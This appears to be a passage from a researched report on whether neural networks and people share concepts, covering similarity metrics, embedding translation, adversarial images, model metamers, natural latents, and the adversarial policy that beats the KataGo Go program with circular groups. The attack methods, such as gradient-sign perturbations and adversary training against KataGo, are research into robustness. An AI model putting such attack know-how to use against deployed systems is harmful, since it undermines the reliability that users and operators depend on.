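In a sample of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle because the sample contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 15 million candidate neighbours. In a sample that large, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their overlap, so the larger sample alone doesn't explain the fall. When k was set to 1 per cent of the sample, whatever its size, the overlap between vision and language models stayed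 stable. These models seem to agree on broad categories but not on which items within them are most similar.

A picture can also have many captions, while the original test gave each picture only one. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that overlap fell when each picture had up to 11 captions or each caption up to 12 pictures, although it attributes this partly to the measure. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also examined many-to-many matches, comparing captions that fitted a picture well with captions that fitted it badly. It was more favourable to convergence, suggesting that the alignment may reflect a semantic code that the human brain also uses.

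The choice of measure can change the conclusion even when the models and pictures stay the same. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs using CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between pairs of vision models under CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent under RSA. Three broad directions of variation accounted for 80 per cent of the CKA weight, so differences in the other directions had little effect on the CKA score. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing description does not fully explain the gap between vision and language models.

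The trend with capability also depends on the data. Testing 55 language models on the Wikipedia pictures, Koepke and colleagues found that recent models did not continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues recovered the trend with more detailed captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). Across 21 language models, the correlation between neighbour overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length doesn't explain the difference. Overlap did not correlate significantly with scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

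These results are compatible, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures and a k of 10, which measures broad agreement. More capable language models may well agree better with vision models about broad categories without agreeing about finer distinctions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain a similarity score.

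### Translating between text embeddings

Models that work with the same kind of data can agree in much more detail. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage of text, and different embedding models usually produce incompatible lists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a network trained to translate one model's embeddings into another's without examples of the same passage embedded by both.

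The translator receives model A's embeddings of a million passages and model B's embeddings of a million different passages. It learns to convert both kinds into a shared space and back out. Training pushes it towards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real embeddings, that recover the original embedding when converted from A to B and back, and that preserve the similarities between passages. In the pair of models used to test these three requirements, removing any one of them reduced the translator's accuracy to zero.

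Jha and colleagues tested the translator by translating a new passage's embedding from A to B and checking whether the closest of 8,192 genuine B embeddings belonged to the same passage. For models trained only on text, it did 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Some pairs of models matched passages correctly without translation, because both were built on the same earlier network, but for others translation raised the match rate from near zero to over 90 per cent. The two models must therefore arrange passages similarly enough for individual passages to be identified, at least for text like the questions and Wikipedia answers used in training.

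The accuracy sometimes fell on unfamiliar kinds of text. For translation from a model called GTR to one called E5, it was 84 per cent on familiar text, 53 per cent on tweets and 1 per cent on medical records. The average cosine similarity (which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction) between the translation and the correct embedding barely changed, from 0.83 on familiar text to 0.82 on medical records, so it did not reveal the drop in accuracy. It was a poor guide even on familiar text, where a simpler method also averaged 0.83 but almost never found the right passage.

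On medical records, two models built on the same earlier network still matched perfectly, and even from GTR to E5 the correct record ranked well above chance on average. Translation into CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, found the right passage at most 35 per cent of the time, even on familiar text. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs because training was unstable, so their results show that good translations exist for many pairs of models, but not how often a single run would find one.

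### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

Similar representations might still lead to different answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, investigated this with 16 language models from 8 families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 800 problems came equally from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each model and problem, they recorded whether the answer was correct and the numbers at each layer for the last token of the input (a token is a word or piece of a word). The main results come from 14 of the models, which make 91 pairs.

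Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the "decision point", the first layer where a probe does better than chance at predicting whether the model will get the answer right. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations. Mean CKA was 0.875 before the decision point and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

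Two other findings support their view that similarity is a poor sign of shared reasoning. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, against 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. Two models with about 70 billion parameters showed a similar gap, although the pattern reversed in mathematics (0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones). The researchers suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, which makes their representations more alike, but their evidence is correlational.

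A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66 per cent accuracy, only about 3 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probes used changed only 1.5 per cent of answers. But this test used only the 5 problems that all 14 models had solved, which gives at most 70 cases, so 1.5 per cent is a single answer. In a larger test, on problems that at least 10 models had solved, 5.5 per cent of answers changed.

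The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is large and consistent across pairs, and the drop was still 0.52 when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. But there are several reasons to doubt that it measures a divergence in reasoning.

The researchers took all the measurements at the end of the input, before the model had produced any output, so they did not compare the reasoning that models write out. The decision point is only the layer where a probe can begin to predict success. If the model does better on some of the four tests than on others, the probe could predict success by recognising which test a problem came from, even if the model has not decided anything.

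The high score before the decision point is weak evidence that the models learned similar abstractions, because untrained models, with random weights, had a mean CKA of 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for the trained models. Usama and Chang conclude that networks of similar design can arrange the same inputs similarly before they have learned anything. But they don't report CKA before and after the decision point for untrained models, or for shuffled problems, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from training.

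Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile with the drop. The paper reports a mean CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which should mostly lie after the decision point. It reports exactly 0.000 for the embedding layer, where each token first becomes a list of numbers, and attributes this to the models' different vocabularies. But even unrelated representations of this width would score well above zero on 800 problems, for the reason Gröger, Wen and Brbić identified. More likely, every prompt ended with the same token, so the layer's output was the same for every problem and nothing remained after subtracting the average. Herbst and colleagues, who measured neighbour overlap on captions, found that agreement between two text-generating models often peaks in later layers, so a late drop is not universal.

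CKA did not track agreement in answers either. It was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). CKA is therefore weak evidence of whether the models' answers agree, both before the decision point, where it is high, and after it, where it is low. The drop does show that a similarity score from one part of a network may not hold in another.

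### What to report with a score

An evaluator who reports a similarity score should give enough detail for a reader to judge whether it applies to the intended use.

- The input sample. The report should state where the inputs came from, how many there were and how the evaluator removed duplicates. Near-identical pictures are easy for any two models to match, and Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches left in their largest samples were duplicates they had missed.
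- The model sample. The 91 pairs in *Convergence Without Understanding* come from only 14 models, including four from the Qwen family and three from Gemma, so they are far from 91 independent results. A reader also needs to know whether the models share training data or an earlier network.
- The layer. On the Wikipedia pictures, Herbst and colleagues found the highest overlap between one vision model and one language model, 0.143, at layers 21 and 30. The final layers never matched best. An evaluator should score the layer that the use depends on, or say how many pairs of layers they searched.
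- The measure and its settings. For neighbour overlap these include k and the size of the sample, since 10 neighbours out of 1,000 and 10 out of a million test very different things.
- The chance baseline. Shuffled inputs show what unrelated representations would score, and untrained networks show how much comes from design alone. Two models that work with the same kind of data give a useful upper comparison. In the same study of layers, a pair of vision models reached 0.538.
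- The spread and the worst slice. A slice is a part of the sample that matters for the use, such as wax fruit or medical records. If 990 inputs have an overlap of 0.9 and the 10 pictures of wax fruit have none, the mean is still 0.89.

To find the spread, an evaluator needs a score for each input. Neighbour overlap provides one. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) describes another method, which maps many models' representations into a common space and compares them there for each input.

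Slices need enough inputs to be informative. If the evaluator finds no differing verdicts among 20 pictures of wax fruit, they can conclude only that the disagreement rate for wax fruit is below about 15 per cent, by the rule of 3/N. The evaluator should choose the slices before seeing the scores, because the worst of a hundred small slices may look bad by chance. Even a large slice chosen in advance gives only an average over its own inputs, and it can expose only the kinds of disagreement that someone thought to include.

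## Searching for inputs on which learners disagree

A test on ordinary data reveals a disagreement only if the sample contains one. A search looks for disagreements directly. It starts from an input, computes which small changes would raise a chosen score, makes those changes and repeats. The choice of score affects what the search can find. The score might reward a wrong label, a conflict between two classifiers, or a match with a network's representation of another picture.

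### Changing a classifier's label but not a person's

To turn a picture x with the correct label y into an adversarial image, an attacker looks for

the change δ that makes loss(x + δ, y) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is a limit on that size, small enough that people hardly notice the change. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, describe the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step. It works out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

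A toy classifier shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "apple" if the total is positive. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. A tester who only adds random noise could therefore conclude that the classifier is stable when it isn't.

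The search uses the limit ε on changes to a picture instead of a human judge, on the assumption that such small changes can't affect what people see. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, point out that this assumption can fail, because people have changed a picture's real category by hand without exceeding the limit.

A successful attack shows that the classifier relies on something people ignore. Golan and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates pets from wild animals. Owners mostly photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the classifier could do well by detecting traces of the camera. It would agree with people about ordinary photographs without having anything like their concept of a pet.

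A search can expose disagreements between learners even if nobody intends an attack. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* says that searching for the most apple-like picture leads to pictures on which people and classifiers disagree, and it raises the possibility that moral concepts are fragile in the same way.

### Making two classifiers disagree

Golan and colleagues designed a search that doesn't need to know the correct label. They call its results controversial stimuli, which are images that two models classify in clearly different ways. To find an image that model A labels 3 and model B labels 7, they maximise

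c(x) = min{p_A(3|x), 1 − p_A(7|x), p_B(7|x), 1 − p_B(3|x)},

where p_A(3|x) is the probability that A gives to the image containing a 3. Because the score is the smallest of the four terms, it is high only if A is confident of a 3 and rejects a 7, and B does the opposite. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75. At least one of the two models must be wrong about each of these, and people's answers then show which.

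The first experiment compared nine models that classify handwritten digits. Thirty people viewed 720 controversial images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models, and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. In a second experiment, another 60 people rated images in the same way for seven models that sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and horses. It had two runs, each with 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones.

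When both models in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, the controversial images were usually unrecognisable to people. One model confidently classified what looked like noise as a 3, and the other confidently classified it as a 7. This happened even with a model whose training had included many pictures that weren't digits. When the pair included a generative model, which also learns what images of each digit look like, the search almost always produced a recognisable digit that matched the generative model's label.

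No model predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did. The ranking of the models also depended on the images. The best digit model overall was generative, but on ordinary digits it predicted people's answers less well than the models trained only on labels did. Someone who used ordinary digits to choose the most human-like model would therefore have chosen one that did worse on the images found by search.

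These were easy tasks. Golan and colleagues also tested only one trained copy of each model, so some of the disagreements may come from randomness in training rather than from the type of model.

### Matching a model's representation

Two learners can also differ in what their abstractions leave out. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with model metamers. A model metamer of a picture is a different picture that produces almost the same numbers at some stage of a network. The word "metamer" comes from research on human vision, where it can refer to two physically different mixtures of light that look the same colour.

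To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activations for a natural picture, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen stage. The match had to be far closer than for two randomly chosen pictures, and the network had to give the metamer and the original the same label. In these networks each stage depends only on earlier ones, so pictures that match at one stage also match at every later stage.

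People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If the network discards only what people also ignore, people should still see a dog. For all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, recognition got worse at later stages and fell nearly to the chance level of about 6 per cent at the last ones. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. The same happened with networks that had learned without labels, and with two speech networks whose metamers people had to match to one of 793 words.

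The search optimised the pictures only to match the activations, not to be unrecognisable, yet the results were far from anything a person would call a dog. This suggests that unrecognisable matches are easy to find, though the method may not sample all possible matches evenly.

An adversarial image looks the same as the original to people, but the network responds to it differently. Metamers expose the opposite error, in which the network responds the same way to two images that look different to people. Reducing one error needn't reduce the other. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of the AlexNet network that resisted adversarial changes about equally well. People recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other.

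Passing the metamer test is weak evidence of a shared concept. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be near-copies of the original. Researchers also cannot currently make metamers for an individual person, because the search requires access to the learner's internal activations. People may therefore have peculiarities of their own that no one can yet test for.

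### Go programs and circular groups

The board game Go is an example where the learner is far better than people on ordinary inputs. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. A good player has to judge whether a group can still be captured.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The researchers measured this exploration in visits per move. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the network's outputs for any position but not to its weights. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as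 training KataGo.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it learned to lure KataGo into building a large circular group of stones and then to capture that group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

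People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, which fails when the group is large. If so, KataGo's concept of a safe group matches the human one in ordinary play but differs from it on circular groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) go further in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, saying that such programs fail to represent circular shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. This claim may be too strong, because Wang and colleagues compared a circular group with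 a position that differed by one stone and found clear differences in a few parts of KataGo's network. The network may therefore represent the circle but use that information incorrectly.

KataGo's developer changed the program's training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions in which the attack was under way. At 32 visits, a later version won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. By the rule of 3/N, this supports a loss rate below about 6 per cent, but only against that adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

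Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on circular positions, which had continued into 2024. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. After each defence, they trained new adversaries.

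| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on circular positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and a newly started adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But nearly all the reliable attacks still used circular groups, with slightly different shapes inside the circle. People find these variations subtle and no harder to defend against, since someone who understands why a circular group is in danger can recognise the same danger in each variation, whereas KataGo had to learn each one separately.

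### Does robust training bring concepts together?

Developers often respond to adversarial images with adversarial training, in which they make new adversarial images throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. If this removes the features that only machines use, networks trained this way should become more like one another and more like people.

There is good evidence that networks become more like one another as they become more robust. Jones, Springer and colleagues subtitled a 2022 paper "inter-architecture similarity increases with robustness", and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites it. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar result for four networks of two general designs, trained on small photographs. It measured the extent to which one network also ignores the changes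 that another ignores. After adversarial training, even networks of different designs ignored mostly the same changes. Agreement was lower between a network with adversarial training and one without.

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared networks with the brains of two macaque monkeys. They used recordings made while the monkeys looked at 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The recordings came from V4 and IT, two areas of the visual cortex involved in recognising objects.

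For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, the researchers found the direction that best separated the two in the representation of each observer (a network or a brain). An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which measures how car-like or plane-like the image is for that observer. They correlated the decision variables of two observers within each category and corrected for noise. The correlation is high if the cars that look most like planes to one observer also look most like planes to the other.

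| Observers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

The adversarially trained networks agreed with one another more than the two monkeys did, but they agreed with the monkeys no more than standard networks did. Among the standard networks, those that classified photographs more accurately agreed less with the monkeys on average. Training on larger datasets didn't help either, and the thirteen networks trained this way had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the monkeys.

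The evidence comes from two monkeys, with about 100 neurons recorded in each, and the pictures may not matter to monkeys as they do to people. The robust networks had also been trained in similar ways, which may explain part of their agreement. The study measured average agreement on pictures that nobody had chosen to cause disagreement, so it doesn't show how closely the networks and the monkeys would agree on pictures found by searching for disagreement.

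Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made vision networks somewhat more like people. Human subjects recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks significantly better than those of standard ones. Training with random changes of the same size did not help, which fits the toy classifier, where random changes mostly cancelled out. But metamers from the late stages of every network were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to attacks did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were (the correlation was 0.31).

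These results are compatible, because adversarial training can remove some of the strange inputs that a network classifies as dogs without changing which ordinary dogs it ranks as most dog-like. The training makes networks more like each other and, in some ways, more like people, but the evidence doesn't show that it gives them human concepts.

A different approach is to change the classifier's input. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a classifier by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that receives copies of each picture at several resolutions and must classify them all consistently. Attacks on this classifier produced changes that people could understand. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and left the white areas as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and added spikes. The essay concludes that learners can converge on human-like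 visual concepts, but only if their design includes some constraint of this kind.

A later re-evaluation disputed the classifier's robustness. The pictures of mountains and dinosaurs still show that at least some changes to an image affected the classifier's label in the same way as they affected people's. But the pictures came from particular attacks. If stronger attacks can fool the classifier with changes that people can't interpret, these pictures don't show that its concept of a mountain matches the human one.

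### A theorem about most convolutional networks

Adversarial images might result from what networks learn or from how they are built. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that many networks are sensitive to small changes in their input even before training.

The networks output a single number and classify an input by whether that number is positive or negative. For any given input whose entries all lie between −1 and 1, if the network's weights are drawn at random from the normal distributions that developers commonly use to start training, then with probability at least 95 per cent, one step in the direction that changes the output fastest flips the output's sign. The length of the step has a fixed limit that doesn't grow with the number of entries.

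The change is small relative to the input because the input is large. If an input has N entries and most of them aren't close to zero, its Euclidean length is roughly proportional to √N, so the change is about a constant times 1/√N of that length. For a picture of a million numbers, this is a constant times one thousandth. The constant depends on the network's design, and the theorem doesn't give its value.

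The main argument, in a slightly simplified form, rests on three facts that hold with high probability for suitable constants a and C:

- The output is at most a in size.
- The output's slope at the starting input is at least C.
- The slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

The slope is therefore at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 over that whole distance. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. Since the output was at most a to begin with, this is enough to change its sign.

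"Most" therefore refers to networks with random weights, not to the trained networks that people use. Training selects weights that would almost never come up by chance, so the 95 per cent doesn't carry over to trained networks. The figure also applies to each input separately. Different inputs may have different exceptions, so the theorem doesn't imply that 95 per cent of networks can be fooled on every input. The proof requires a constant number of layers, limits on how much the layers widen, and a smooth activation function (the function that a network applies to the numbers at each layer). The smoothness requirement excludes the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar methods to work for it.

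The theorem shows that a network can be sensitive to tiny changes without having learned anything misleading from its data. It isn't evidence that two learners' concepts differ, because an untrained network has no concept of an apple. For a network to agree with people on every slightly altered picture, training would have to remove this sensitivity, which is usually present at the start, and the experiments with standard networks suggest that ordinary training doesn't.

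### When a search finds nothing

A search can come up empty for several reasons, and agreement is only one of them.

The search may have got stuck. Most searches repeatedly make small changes that improve the score, so they can stop at an input that every small change makes worse, even when a much better input exists elsewhere. For some pairs of digits and models, Golan and colleagues' search never reached a score of 0.75. This must happen if the two models assign exactly the same images to the two digits, but it can also happen if they don't.

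The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go are a clearer example. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, so those versions looked robust. The adversary from round 9 beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck and that those versions were no more robust than the final one.

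The attack may also have been too weak. Ismalej and colleagues trained networks to recognise digits, each against one of three single-step attacks, and tested each network on the attack used in its training. The network that seemed to do best had been trained against an attack that changes the most sensitive pixel by ε and the others by less. But at the same ε, this attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for the fast gradient sign method. When the researchers applied all three attacks to every network, that network's representations shifted more than those of the other defended networks at medium and larger values of ε. The networks were very small, but developers of any defence can make the same mistake if they test it on a single attack.

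An evaluator also can't apply the rule of 3/N to failed attacks, because they aren't independent random draws. A thousand attempts with one method may all fall in the same small region of inputs, and the next attacker may use another method.

An evaluator can still report how hard they searched. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary. After the nine rounds of defence, an adversary trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo won most games at 512 visits. This gives a buyer a rough idea of how much computation an attack takes today, though a more efficient method could reduce that amount without any change to KataGo.

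### Machines that agree with each other but not with people

Adversarial inputs often transfer, which means that an input made to fool one network also fools others. If networks A and B both label an altered apple "toaster", they agree with each other about that picture but not with people. Their shared error suggests that they have converged on a concept of a toaster that people don't have.

Let H be a person, and let d be the disagreement rate under some input distribution. Whenever A and H disagree about an input, either A and B disagree about it or B and H do. It follows that

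d(A, H) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, H),

and the same holds with A and B swapped. If A and B disagree on at most 1 per cent of inputs, their disagreement rates with the person are therefore within 1 percentage point of each other. Both rates could be 2 per cent or 60 per cent. Agreement between machines lets an evaluator who has compared one of them with people apply the result to the other, for the same inputs, but it can't replace the comparison with people.

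Go programs share an error in this way. The adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained only against KataGo won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is very unlikely to have won by playing well. The rates also understate how much the programs have in common. The original adversary won only 2.5 per cent of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, but after further training it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. People have also used circular groups to beat several other leading programs.

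Because the weakness persisted when the design changed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. An opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. If so, adding more programs trained by self-play to a comparison would increase agreement without making it more likely that they are right about circular groups.

A search for controversial stimuli misses shared errors of this kind because it looks only for inputs on which the models differ. The search is more useful when the models are more varied. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 network designs by how well attacks transfer between them. It finds that changing the design affects transfer more than changing the random initialization or training settings. Ten networks of the same design are therefore a poor check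 on each other, though the Go results show that even a very different design can share the error.

Many errors are not shared between networks. Feather and colleagues tested networks on each other's metamers and found that they generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network. The metamers they did recognise were mostly ones that people recognised too. An evaluator could therefore use a panel of other networks as a quick first check for one network's peculiarities. Finding the errors that the whole panel shares requires a check that doesn't rely on the same kind of learning, such as a person looking at the picture or, in Go, the rules for when stones are captured.

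## Proving agreement for every learner with natural latents

A proof can cover learners that nobody has built yet, which a search cannot test. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove such a result in *Natural Latents* for learners that make identical predictions about part of the world. If a latent variable in one learner's model meets two conditions, any other learner whose own latent fully explains the same observations must also have the information in that variable, whatever that learner's design. The result is worst-case over learners, but with noisy data it limits only the average difference over inputs. It can also fail badly when the learners' predictions are close but not identical.

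### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a model that assigns probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of values, but they may use different latent variables to explain the observations.

Suppose that a supermarket receives crates of apples, and that each crate holds a single variety, either Gala or Braeburn. X₁ is a detailed scan of an apple from the top of a crate, and X₂ is a scan of one from the bottom. If Alice's latent is the variety, it meets two conditions:

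- *Mediation.* Given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. If Alice already knows that the crate holds Galas, the top apple tells her nothing more about the bottom one.
- *Redundancy.* Each observation is enough to work out the latent. Alice can identify the variety from either apple.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are independent.

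A latent can meet one condition and fail the other. "The variety and the exact weight of the top apple" mediates but isn't redundant, because nobody can work out that weight from the bottom apple. A variable with only one possible value is trivially redundant but doesn't mediate, because it doesn't explain why the two apples look alike.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural and that Bob's latent mediates. Three steps show that Bob's latent determines Alice's.

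1. Alice can compute her latent from X₁ or from X₂, and the two answers always match. Bob gives the observations the same probabilities, so the answers always match in his model too.
2. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the answer from X₁ is independent of the answer from X₂.
3. Two answers that are independent and always match can take only one value. If Gala and Braeburn were both still possible, independence would sometimes put a Gala at the top of the crate and a Braeburn at the bottom.

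Each value of Bob's latent therefore leaves only one possible value for Alice's.

The redundancy condition is also necessary. Suppose Alice wants a latent that is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Bob could use X₁, which mediates because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition. The argument assumes that Alice's latent also mediates. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of any latent but carries no information.

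If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information in different codes. A natural latent contains the least information of any mediator and the most of any redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition they don't prove, that many learners will therefore come to use natural latents. A learner with limited capacity to pass on information has a reason to keep the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with losing some of its inputs has a reason to track whatever is redundant.

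### Which learners and inputs the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any learner, Bob, that gives X₁ and X₂ the same probabilities as Alice does and whose latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent. The independence only has to hold in Bob's own model. These conditions do not refer to a learner's design, senses or goals. However, the theorem does not cover a learner with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera if the observations include colour, because only the first makes predictions about colour.

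The theorem guarantees less than a shared concept in the everyday sense. Bob can satisfy it by storing the whole scan of the top apple, since the scan determines the variety, even if he never separates Galas from Braeburns. Working out the variety from his latent might also take a lot of computation. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and add that the learners still have to discover which words refer to which latents. Some useful concepts also don't correspond to natural latents. People often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine, which matters for anyone who wants to use natural latents as targets for values.

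When the conditions hold exactly, the agreement extends to every input that is possible under the shared model, so the result is worst-case over inputs too. But a little noise usually makes an exact natural latent impossible. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a fair bit X₁ and a second bit X₂, which is a copy of X₁ 99 per cent of the time and a fresh coin toss the other 1 per cent. If X₂ were always a copy, the bit itself would be a natural latent, but the coin tosses make all four combinations of X₁ and X₂ possible. Suppose that Alice sees only X₁, Bob sees only X₂, and they must always write down the same answer. When X₁ is 0, X₂ may be 0 or 1, so Bob must write the same answer in both cases. The same reasoning applies to Alice, so the only answer they can be certain of sharing is a constant.

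The mutual information between the two bits, which is the average amount that one reveals about the other, falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits. Any theorem for realistic data must therefore allow the conditions to hold only approximately.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short of each condition in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the model and a version of it in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. It equals the average amount that X₁ still reveals about X₂ once someone knows the latent. The redundancy error is the conditional entropy H(Λ | X), the average uncertainty about the latent Λ that remains after seeing one observation X. If Λ_A is Alice's latent and Λ_B is Bob's, then

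H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ mediation error of Λ_B + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂).

The right-hand side has no term for Bob's design, so the bound holds for every learner in the class, although every term is an average over inputs.

To illustrate the bound, Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The median is whichever side came up more often, counting a tie as heads. Before flipping, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The two batches are X₁ and X₂.

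The coin's bias mediates between the two batches with no error, because the flips are independent given the bias. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines this median exactly, while the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Using the larger redundancy error for both batches, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, by 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately tightens the bound to 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

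The average of 0.058 bits hides large differences between cases. The table shows approximately how well the second batch predicts the first batch's median.

| Heads in the second batch | Chance that the first batch's median is heads | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51% | 1.00 bits |
| 520 | 82% | 0.68 bits |
| 550 | 99% | 0.09 bits |
| 600 | over 99.99% | under 0.001 bits |

All totals from 0 to 1,000 heads are equally likely, so only about a tenth of second batches have between 450 and 550 heads. Those batches account for more than 95 per cent of the average error. The median is an almost perfectly shared concept for most coins but almost completely ambiguous for a nearly fair one.

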